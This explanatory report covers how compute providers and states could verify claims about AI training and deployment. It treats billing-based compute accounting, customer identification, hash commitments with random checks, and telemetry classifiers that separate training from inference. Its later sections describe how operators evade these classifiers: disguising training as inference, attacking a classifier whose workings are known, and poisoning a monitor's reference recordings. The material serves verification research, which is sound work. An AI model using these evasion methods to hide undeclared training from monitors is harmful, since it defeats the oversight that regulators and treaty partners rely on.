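# Verifying AI systems at compute providers in many countries

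## What is verified at a compute provider, and who needs to trust the result?

A compute provider is an organisation that runs AI chips in data centres and rents them out or uses them itself. Verification at a compute provider means checking a claim about an AI system against evidence from those data centres. The claim might concern how much computation went into a model, what data it was trained on, or which version the public is now using. The party making the claim is called the prover and the party checking it is called the verifier, and either can be a company or a state.

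AI chips are processors built for very large amounts of parallel arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, though Google and others design their own. A cluster is thousands of these chips wired together in a building that draws megawatts of power. Clusters do two main kinds of AI work. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. A workload is any program run on AI chips, whether for training or inference.

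The size of a workload is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* presents training totals from a database maintained by the research group Epoch AI. When a developer publishes no total, Epoch AI estimates one, mainly from the hardware and how long it ran. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Training totals for notable models have grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models have no figure, and many of these are the newest leading models. Outsiders therefore often have neither a figure for the size of a training run nor a way to test one.

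Compute providers are a natural place to verify AI work. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use for training and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A verifier with access to a few firms could therefore reach a large part of the world's AI work. Chips are also easier to track than the other inputs to AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that electricity has too many other uses to be a useful measure of AI work, while data and algorithms take up so little space that anyone can hide them.

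### One model, four countries

Suppose a developer in country A rents 10,000 AI chips from a provider in country B for 100 days and trains a model on them. The developer then copies the finished weights to a data centre in country C, where a second provider serves the model to users in country D. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the training run takes about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twenty-seventh of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose also that the four countries have agreed that developers must declare every large workload, keep certain biological data out of training, and test a model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before serving it widely.

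No government has the whole system on its territory. Country A has the company and its staff. Country B hosts the training, but after the 100 days other customers use the chips, and mostly records remain in B. Country C hosts the weights and the machines that produce the outputs. Country D, whose residents use the model, may have no relevant hardware.

D's government can send questions to the model like any other customer. Baker and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because it would miss deployments that are not public and reveal little about how the developer trained the model, and because a dishonest operator might recognise the test traffic and treat it differently. To learn more, D needs evidence from B and C, or from someone it trusts there. On the legal side, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a state can impose its rules on machines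 inside its borders far more easily than on machines abroad, where other states may contest the attempt.

### Who distrusts whom

How hard verification is depends mostly on whether the verifier trusts the people who run the building.

In the easier setting, the provider is honest and the doubt concerns its customer, the developer. A regulator asks how many chips the developer rented and for how long, and the provider answers from its own records. The developer can mislabel its work, but it cannot alter the provider's meters or invoices. The provider therefore supplies evidence, and may even carry out checks on the verifier's behalf. It remains unclear how much the provider can see and how much of that it is allowed to share.

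In the harder setting, a foreign verifier distrusts the provider, or distrusts a host state that could order the provider to lie. Suppose D suspects that C's government wants an untested model to stay in service. D must then verify the invoices, power readings and software logs from C as well, because the suspect produced them. The suspect also controls the doors, the cables and the staff, and can open up the chips. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on these techniques, concludes that evidence chips generate about themselves is likely to be insufficient on its own against a state-level adversary who controls the data centre. Measurements from outside the machines should resist some forms of manipulation better, though they are coarser.

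The developer also distrusts the verifier. Its weights are worth a great deal of money and, to some governments, a military advantage, so it will not open its cluster to a foreign inspector who might copy them. A verification scheme will therefore not be installed unless it satisfies both sides. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) requires that a monitoring device prevent the prover from smuggling significant amounts of information past it and prevent the verifier from extracting the prover's secrets through it.

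If an undeclared training run is discovered in B, the developer, the provider, or B's government acting through either of them could be responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest reporting duties as a way to tell them apart. A provider or host state can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own machines or soil before a foreign verifier does. Reporting the violation directs suspicion at the party named, while staying silent makes the provider or host state a suspect too. This works only if providers can see enough to notice violations, and it is far from clear that they can when the customer's data is encrypted.

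### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues break the problem into four claims. If all four are true, then nobody has used AI compute on a large scale in breach of the rules. Two concern declared workloads, which the prover has reported to the verifier, and two concern what the prover may have left out.

- The declared workload is the one that actually ran. The developer says that it trained on a particular dataset for 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the verifier needs assurance that this process, and no other, produced these weights. In C, the corresponding claim is that the outputs sent to D come from the declared model and not from a modified copy. If the provider says that some of its chips were busy with weather forecasts, that needs checking too.
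- The declared workload has the properties that the rules require. A declaration can be perfectly honest and still describe a violation. The developer might report its true dataset, with the prohibited biological sequences in it, and hope that nobody looks closely, or it might openly serve a model that never had its weapons test.
- Declared workloads account for all the use of known data centres. Checking this is compute accounting. The provider in B had 10,000 chips for 100 days, or one million chip-days. If the declared run needed only 700,000 of them, the remaining 300,000 would be enough to run 3,000 chips for the whole period, and somebody has to explain what they did.
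- Nobody has hidden compute. The developer might have done its forbidden work at a site that no one has declared, in an unreported hall of a known data centre, or on a large number of chips scattered over many places.

Unlike the others, the last claim cannot be established by inspecting the data centres in B and C, however thoroughly. Smuggling gives an idea of the scale of the problem. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in the country. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2023.) Smuggled chips are missing from the export records with which a foreign verifier would begin its count, even though they need not be in secret data centres and China's government may know where they are.

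A prover who wants to cheat needs to defeat only one of the four checks and will pick the weakest. If three of them would each catch a violation 95% of the time and the fourth 20% of the time, the whole scheme catches it about 20% of the time. Baker and colleagues note that a prover could also combine small violations, taking some unexplained chip-days in B and some from a hidden site, so that neither is large enough to matter alone. They suggest adding a safety margin, for example by setting each check's threshold at half the size of the violation the scheme is meant to catch. They also propose six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

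"Large-scale" here means the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. The limit is deliberate because checking smaller workloads would intrude on ordinary businesses and eventually on home computers, and because most of the methods rely on sampling and estimates that cannot distinguish a small violation from noise. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous. A successful check also does not show that the rule was worth having, since a verifier can confirm that a model scores below some limit on a test without knowing whether the test measures the danger.

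### Commitments and random checks

No verifier can observe everything a data centre does in real time, because there is too much data and most of it is secret. Instead, the prover usually commits to a fixed set of records at the time, and the verifier examines a few of them later.

A commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of a piece of data, makes this possible. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and finding a different file that gives it is computationally infeasible. Suppose the provider in C records every request from D together with the model's output, and sends D's verifier the hash of each record the same day. The hashes do not reveal what the users wrote. A month later, the verifier picks some of the hashes and demands the original records, perhaps for examination in a sealed facility that reports only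 whether they pass. If the provider has altered a record, its hash will not match the one sent earlier.

A commitment does not guarantee that a record is true. If the provider recorded a false output before hashing it, exposing the falsehood takes a further test, such as running the same request through the declared model again. The provider might also leave some records out. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want devices on the cables to hash all the traffic that enters or leaves the data centre, so that the provider cannot choose what to include. The provider has to store all the hashed data for as long as the agreement lasts, since it cannot answer a challenge with data it has deleted.

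How many records must the verifier open? Let *p* be the share of records that are false. One record drawn at random is honest with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* independent draws all turn up honest records is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks when 0.1% of the records are false. Here *p* is 0.001, and 0.999 to the power of 3,200 is about 0.04, so the verifier has about a 96% chance of catching the prover. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 3,200 checks give the same chance for a million records or a trillion. This is why sampling remains practical for very large data centres.

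The number of random checks needed depends heavily on *p*, the share of records that are false. For a 95% chance of detection, the verifier needs roughly 3/*p* checks, or about 300 if 1% of the records are false and about 30,000 if 0.01% are. A verifier who makes 3,200 checks has about a 27% chance of catching a prover who falsifies 0.01% of its records. If the whole violation is one record in a billion, such as a single answer that helped somebody make a weapon, the same number of checks has about a one in 300,000 chance of finding it. Random checks suit violations that need a lot of computation, because these leave many false records.

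The formula also assumes that the prover cannot predict which records the verifier will choose, and that opening a false record always exposes it. Neither assumption holds automatically. If the follow-up test detects only half of the false records it is applied to, *p* effectively halves, and the 96% drops to about 80%.

### Where the compute stands

Whether the four-country case is typical depends on where the chips are and which chips are counted. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted 187 cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres near one city, in 39 countries for six large American and Chinese cloud providers. Of these, 101 in 30 countries offered GPUs, including 27 in mainland China and 22 in the United States. The H100, the most powerful training chip of the time, was available in only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

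The same team's 2025 census covered nine providers, three of them European. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 regions had AI chips. Those regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suitable for training. In the running example, the developer would therefore have had about two dozen candidates for country B among the large public clouds and a few more for country C.

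A count of regions gives equal weight to small and enormous installations. Epoch AI tracked chips through customs records and production data, and estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. An older Epoch AI series, based on known GPU clusters, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15% in May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the cluster dataset covered only 10–20% of global performance, so China's lower share in the newer estimate may be due as much to the change of method as to a real decline.

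| What the source counts | Date | United States | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with GPUs (Lehdonvirta and colleagues) | October 2023 | 22 | 27 | 52 |
| Cloud regions with AI chips (ITPro) | 2025 | 26 | 22 | 84, of which 27 in the EU |
| Performance of known GPU clusters (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| AI compute delivered since 2022 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

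Publicly known AI computing power is limited outside the two leading countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of operational AI chips. The United Arab Emirates, however, completes large projects about as fast as anyone. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so any register of data centres will quickly go out of date.

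Data centres are often run by companies from other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, based on public information. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but their share by investment value was 48%, and 56% among projects with a reported AI use. Chinese companies' share by value was 5%, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes little. So the provider in B may well answer to a government in A, or in a fifth country, as well as to its host. Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for 36% of the investment value.

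## What can a compute provider learn from its own records?

The cheapest evidence about an AI workload is the records a compute provider already keeps. To bill its customers, a company that rents out 10,000 chips has to know who is renting which machines and for how long. These records are most useful when the provider is honest and only its customer is in doubt.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using compute providers as regulatory intermediaries. Governments already give similar duties to intermediaries in other industries. Banks report suspicious transfers, and airlines check passengers' identities and turn some of them away. Compute providers hold a similar position between regulators and AI developers. There are far fewer of them than banks, each usually serves several developers, and order size alone identifies the few customers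 who matter. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes four roles for providers, some more practical than others.

- As a securer, the provider protects the model weights and data in its buildings. Good ordinary security stops most opportunists, but almost certainly not a hacking group with a state behind it.
- As a record keeper, it stores who used which machines and when, so that investigators can trace a model to a company after an accident. Providers do most of this already.
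- As a verifier, it checks who the customer is, what type of workload is running and how much computation it takes. It cannot check the training data without reading the customer's files.
- As an enforcer, it cuts off customers who break the rules. Providers can close an account today, but they cannot block one particular model, because they do not see which model is running.

### What is already on file

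Heim and colleagues worked out what information compute providers hold by studying privacy policies and public data and by talking to the companies, including in six interviews in late 2023 and early 2024.

| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing and allocation | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
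| Cluster telemetry | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by changing the workload at some cost in speed |
| Machine telemetry | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Contents | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

### Identifying the customer

An accurate usage record helps little if the name on it is false. Banks deal with this through know-your-customer checks, and Microsoft had already suggested something similar for AI when *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gave the first full proposal. The process would go roughly as follows for the developer who wants 10,000 chips in country B.

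1. The provider establishes which company it is dealing with. It collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number, and compares them with government registries.
2. The provider identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control the company. Egan and Heim use the American definition, which covers anyone who has substantial control or holds at least 25% of the ownership. For each owner the provider records a date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number.
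3. The developer explains in general terms what it wants the chips for, and the provider looks into anyone to whom the developer will sublet them.
4. The provider adds up the customer's chip-hours, converts them into FLOP and compares the total with a threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80%. A customer who reaches the threshold without having passed the checks loses access.
5. The provider compares the customer with a high-risk profile written by the government and reports any match. Warning signs include a place on a sanctions list, money of unclear origin, and a request for much more compute than the leading models of the day need.

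The threshold exempts most customers from the whole procedure. Egan and Heim wanted to set it initially at about the compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. They expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or at least as much. Customers who want thousands of connected chips also have to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, so the provider learns of the project before it starts. A high threshold leaves out smaller models, however, and Egan and Heim concede that some of these already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons.

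A customer's stated purpose is the hardest item to confirm. If a customer says it will run inference but its usage looks like training, the provider may notice, depending on how well workload classifiers work. Usage patterns would not reveal a false purpose that involves the same type of workload as the stated one.

Governments have adopted the idea piecemeal. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify all their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised, based on a copy from March 2025. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes how the US government has instead attached customer checks to chip exports case by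 case. For instance, one rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows certain chips to be exported to China only if the recipient rigorously screens remote users. Haslam's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, issued an interim rule on remote access to AI hardware in November 2026.

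The proposed checks have also become more demanding. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that sellers making high-risk chip sales use specialised software to search corporate filings for hidden owners, and that accredited auditors confirm they did so. The auditors would also look for "self-blinding", as when a company tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

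### Counting the computation

Compute accounting starts from the same records. Avellar and Grunewald, who build on Heim and colleagues, give the formula

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

The peak is the highest speed the chip can reach. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that the chips achieve in practice, which is well below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Take 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of 989 teraFLOP per second (9.89 × 10¹⁴), running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

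(9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 × 10,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The provider knows from its bills how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Without telemetry, it has to assume the utilisation, and any error in that assumption changes the total in proportion. The estimate above is a third too high if the true utilisation is 30%, and a fifth too low if it is 50%. The chips' peak speed is also uncertain, because it depends on how many bits the customer uses for each number. The figure of 989 teraFLOP per second is for 16-bit arithmetic, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

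| Utilisation | Total with 16-bit numbers | Total with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 100% (upper limit) | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 15.4 × 10²⁵ |

Whether this matters depends on the rule's threshold. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and this cluster would pass that figure at only 13% utilisation. A limit of 3 × 10²⁵ would be much harder to apply, since the customer would cross it between 38% and 40% utilisation. For a limit of 10²⁶, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order, the provider could clear the customer without knowing the utilisation, if it was sure that the customer used 16-bit arithmetic.

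Even specialists' estimates can be imprecise. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Using the H100's peak 16-bit performance, the formula gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for that cluster, so about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time.

Providers can replace the assumed utilisation with measurements. AI chips contain counters that track the instructions they carry out, and the flow of data to and from a chip's memory also indicates how heavily the chip is being used. But reading the counters generally requires privileged software on the machine, and some customers rent bare machines and install all the software themselves. The provider can still measure the power use and network traffic of those machines. Power use is not proportional to the work done, so the provider would have to calibrate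 the relationship for each type of chip.

Even a perfect count of the compute used would not give the size of a single training run, because it would include experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that a project's total compute is perhaps two to four times that of the training itself. On that estimate, a recorded total of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could mean a finished model trained with anything from 0.8 to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that falls on both sides of the European threshold. Compute accounting is therefore better at ruling out a large run than at proving that one took place.

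### Auditing what providers supply

Rules about records also need enforcing. Egan and Heim write that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

Avellar and Grunewald propose provisioning audits to establish how many FLOP of AI compute a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. They intend the audits for a case in which the United States sells chips to a foreign provider on condition that it limits how much compute it supplies to customers outside the United States. BIS could then use the audits to check whether the provider had kept to the limit.

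The provider would collect its allocation logs and billing records for the period, link them to each customer, and add any power or utilisation data it had. It would then apply the formula, using a default utilisation if it had no measurement, and add up each customer's jobs. After comparing the result with the total chip-hours billed, it would report each customer's FLOP twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor, with the supporting records. To limit the intrusion, BIS could restrict the audits to heavy users in high-risk countries.

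Half-yearly reports suit a cap on cumulative use, but they are slow for anything urgent. A 90-day training run could start and finish between two reports, and the model could be in service before anyone read about it. In the cross-check, the provider compares two sets of its own figures, so the check would catch mistakes and careless fraud but not a provider that altered both sets consistently. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on documents that the inspected party could falsify. They rate the audits as new, relatively invasive and of medium effectiveness, meaning that a sophisticated actor could find a way round them. These ratings are their own judgement, not the result of trials. BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors.

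Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, takes a similar view of provider records in general. He rates billing data as usable now and customer identification as achievable in the near term, but notes that no one has tested whether such reporting is accurate and complete when people try to cheat.

### What honest records miss

A provider's records may be accurate and still not show who is using its chips. A reseller that rents 10,000 chips and sublets them to twenty companies can appear as a single large account. The 2024 US proposal would have required foreign resellers of US cloud services to identify their customers too, but this helps only to the extent that each reseller identifies them correctly.

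Front companies are harder to deal with because their documents may be genuine. Avellar and Grunewald consider comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, so that a provider would question a biology laboratory with an enormous compute bill. They expect this to fail against a sophisticated actor, who could set up or buy a company for which such a bill looks normal. Heim and colleagues point to how banks investigate risky clients more deeply, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the owners. Doing this for every cloud customer would be far too expensive, but it seems reasonable for the few who rent thousands of chips.

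A developer that uses its own data centre has no outside provider to check it. Heim and colleagues argue that calling the work internal should not exempt such a company from checks. They also warn that when the provider and developer are the same firm, or close partners, they have unusually strong reasons to agree on a false report. They suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and licences that a dishonest provider could lose. Ansari adds that each provider's records cover only its own customers, so nobody sees the total computing power used by a developer with several providers.

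Finally, providers promise not to read their customers' code and data, and some sell services designed to make reading them impossible. In the running example, the provider in B can confirm that the developer had 10,000 chips for 100 days, but not that it kept the prohibited biological sequences out of the training data. The provider in C can say how many chips are serving the model, but not whether the model is the one that passed the weapons test.

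### Privacy and cost

Customers may object, with some reason, that a provider that reports to a government can't be trusted with their secrets. Heim and colleagues mention a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and US orders in 2022 that gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They reply that a provider can keep records without handing them over, and could report only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They add that the scheme would apply to a few large companies, while privacy laws such as the European GDPR mainly protect individuals.

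The last point is only partly convincing. The home addresses and birth dates of beneficial owners are personal data, and a developer may regard the size of its training run as a trade secret even though no privacy law covers it. Reporting only on suspicion is more reassuring to a customer who trusts its own government, but a customer abroad still has to trust the provider's government not to demand the unreported records. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could instead report to the customer's home government, at least among allies.

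Egan and Heim expect a compute scheme to cost far less than banks' efforts to prevent financial crime. They cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on those efforts in 2022. A compute scheme would involve few customers and a few rich providers, which already have the usage data. Heim and colleagues are more concerned about smaller providers, because new duties could make it harder for them to enter the market.

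The cost will also stay low only if the threshold rises as training runs grow. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is about 94 times the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a customer scheme fixed at that level would cover many companies far from the frontier. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a dangerous model could fall below a raised threshold.

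## Can a provider tell training from inference without reading customers' data?

Suppose the provider in country C has rented 5,000 chips to a customer who says they are for inference. If the customer used them to train an undeclared model, the bill would look the same. But the provider can measure side effects of the work, such as power use and memory traffic, without reading the customer's code or data. Workload classification means inferring the type of workload from signals like these. In three studies from 2026, researchers tested it on real chips. They recognised ordinary training almost every time but missed some disguised training, and no study used more than eight chips at once.

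### Why training leaves a different trace

Inference consists of forward passes, in which the chip runs data through the model's weights to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the model's errors, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights to reduce those errors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it. A developer can spread that energy use over a longer period, but can reduce the total only by training less.

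*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that the optimizer update is the most distinctive part of training. During the update, the chip mostly moves weights in and out of memory, so its power draw briefly dips. During inference, reading a prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while generating the answer depends more on memory speed. An inference server also handles many requests at once, which start and finish at different times, so its power draw fluctuates irregularly.

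In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, in a regular cycle that repeats about once a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) puts the calculating phase at 55–80% of each cycle.

No single measurement separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 non-training configurations on an H100 had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic within the training range. Number format is also an unreliable indicator. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that developers have trained large models with the low-precision numbers sometimes associated with inference. They see more promise in monitoring whether the weights in memory keep changing, but estimate that this could take up to three years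 to develop.

Researchers therefore combine many readings in a classifier. They run workloads of known type, cut the recordings into short windows and describe each window with numbers such as the average power, how much it varies and how regularly it repeats. A program then searches for combinations of these numbers that separate training from everything else. Rahman and Tajdari used random forests, in which several hundred decision trees vote on each window, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. Both pairs tested their forests on runs or models left out of the fitting, because a program can score well on the recordings used to fit it just by matching them.

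### Reading the chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second from nine of the counters built into Nvidia's chips: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the rest of the computer. The readings contain no code, weights or training data, and taking them does not noticeably slow the workload. More detailed profiling tools can make a workload take 13 to 54 times as long.

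The study covers 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that Rahman and Tajdari had disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted the classifier to eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work.

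In April 2026, Ansari rated workload classification as usable with cooperative cloud providers, citing an earlier result of 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. He added that nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari then ran such a test in five rounds. In each round, they devised new disguises that exploited the classifier's weaknesses, then refitted it with the new examples. This produced 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had examples of a family, it detected every run in that family.

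A provider also has to detect disguises it has never seen. To test this, Rahman and Tajdari fitted the classifier to all but one of the families of disguises, then tested it on the one they had left out. For disguises designed without access to the classifier, it detected 95.2% on average, but only 59% for the worst family. In the final round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and at first up to 94% of the disguised training escaped detection. After the classifier was refitted with related attacks, it detected 87% of one unseen family and 43% of the other.

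These results suggest that a provider should keep its classifier secret and update it often. Secrecy would be difficult in a scheme between countries that distrust each other, because an operator may refuse to allow monitoring software that it has not inspected.

### What 3.06% means for 100,000 chips

If Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate applies, a provider with 100,000 chips, none of them used for training, would see the classifier wrongly flag about 3,060 chips in each 30-second window. With 2,880 windows in a day, that comes to about 8.8 million false flags a day.

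Now add some chips that really are training. The classifier catches 98.9% of them, but the false flags remain.

| Additional chips that are training | Correct flags per window | False flags per window | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 3,060 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 3,060 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 9,890 | 3,060 | 76% |

With 1,000 chips in training, about three in four flags fall on innocent customers, even though the classifier is right 98% of the time, because training is rare.

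The provider can reduce false alarms by counting each chip's flags over an hour, which contains 120 windows. If the errors were independent, a chip that wasn't training would be flagged about four times and a training chip about 119 times, so ignoring chips with fewer than 60 flags would remove practically all the false alarms. But the errors are probably not independent, because a program that resembles training at noon will still resemble it at one o'clock. In the worst case, the 3.06% false-alarm rate comes from a few unusual workloads that the classifier gets wrong every time, and the provider would have to ask those customers what they are running.

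The true error rate probably lies between these extremes. Rahman and Tajdari also report 100% accuracy on new, undisguised runs when the classifier was trained on the same GPU model, which suggests that combining the windows of a run removes many errors. But they acknowledge that real data centres run a wider variety of programs than they tested, and their samples did not include a server answering many users at once, so a provider would need to measure the rate on its own customers.

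A large training run needs many connected chips, so 3,060 flags scattered across hundreds of customers are much less suspicious than 3,060 on one customer's cluster. The provider can combine the distribution of flags with its billing records. It can also raise the confidence threshold for a flag if it is willing to miss more training.

### Measuring the power from outside

Whoever controls the machine's software can interfere with the built-in counters, so Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their own probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted recordings of models it had never seen into training, inference and other work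 with 97% accuracy.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four strategies. A classifier trained only on ordinary recordings missed some of them. When they added examples of three strategies to its training data, it caught at least 99% of recordings of the fourth in three out of four cases. The exception was a light form of training that changes only a small part of the model, where it caught between 48% and 88% of recordings. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this disguise, so the result is little evidence that it would catch a new one.

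Disguising training slowed it by 28–69% in measurements on four of the models. At those rates, a 90-day run would take between 125 and 290 days on the same chips. That delay might rule out secretly training a frontier model, but not necessarily making a smaller modification to an existing one.

An external probe raises a privacy problem that the slow counters mostly avoid. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and used patterns of activity inside certain models to reconstruct users' text. A probe that takes ten million readings a second may therefore record some of the information that the provider promised not to read. Classification does not need that much detail. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the rate to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%.

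### Checking against the declaration

A classifier fitted to examples of training may miss training that is disguised in a way nobody anticipated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a model only to recordings of the work that the operator had declared. The model flags anything that looks different. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle, all on a single H200 with a language model of 168 million parameters.

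On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes of 5 to 240 seconds in the declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For the others, which set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate is uncertain because the chip ran inference for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. Half an hour is too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour during inference. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, not what the work was. When the chip ran non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The method is therefore better suited to a facility whose operator must declare all work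 than to a public cloud whose customers may run what they like.

The monitor depends on its reference, the set of recordings that defines normal work. In one of Kimpson's tests, the reference left out idling, and the monitor raised the alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, a fault anybody would notice. In another, the recordings used to fit the model were inconsistent with those used to set its alarm threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes while raising no alarms on declared work. Training in the reference had a similar effect. If an operator secretly trains while the verifier is recording, the monitor later classes hidden training as normal, and a few per cent of the recordings can be enough to cause this.

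A monitor that flags nothing therefore doesn't prove that no training is happening. The verifier can test the monitor by running known training on the chip. This test exposed the monitor with inconsistent recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of the test windows. But the test didn't reveal the problem when the threshold recordings contained a small amount of training. That monitor still flagged over 99% of openly run training but missed a hidden run completely. Kimpson concludes that the verifier must witness the reference recordings. They should also cover several days, since a monitor using a short reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

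### When the operator controls the machine

The studies make different assumptions about who is cheating. In an ordinary rental, the customer controls its own programs but not the operating system, so the provider can read the counters directly and Rahman and Tajdari's results apply without changes. If the customer rents a bare machine and controls all the software, the provider would need a protected way to read the counters.

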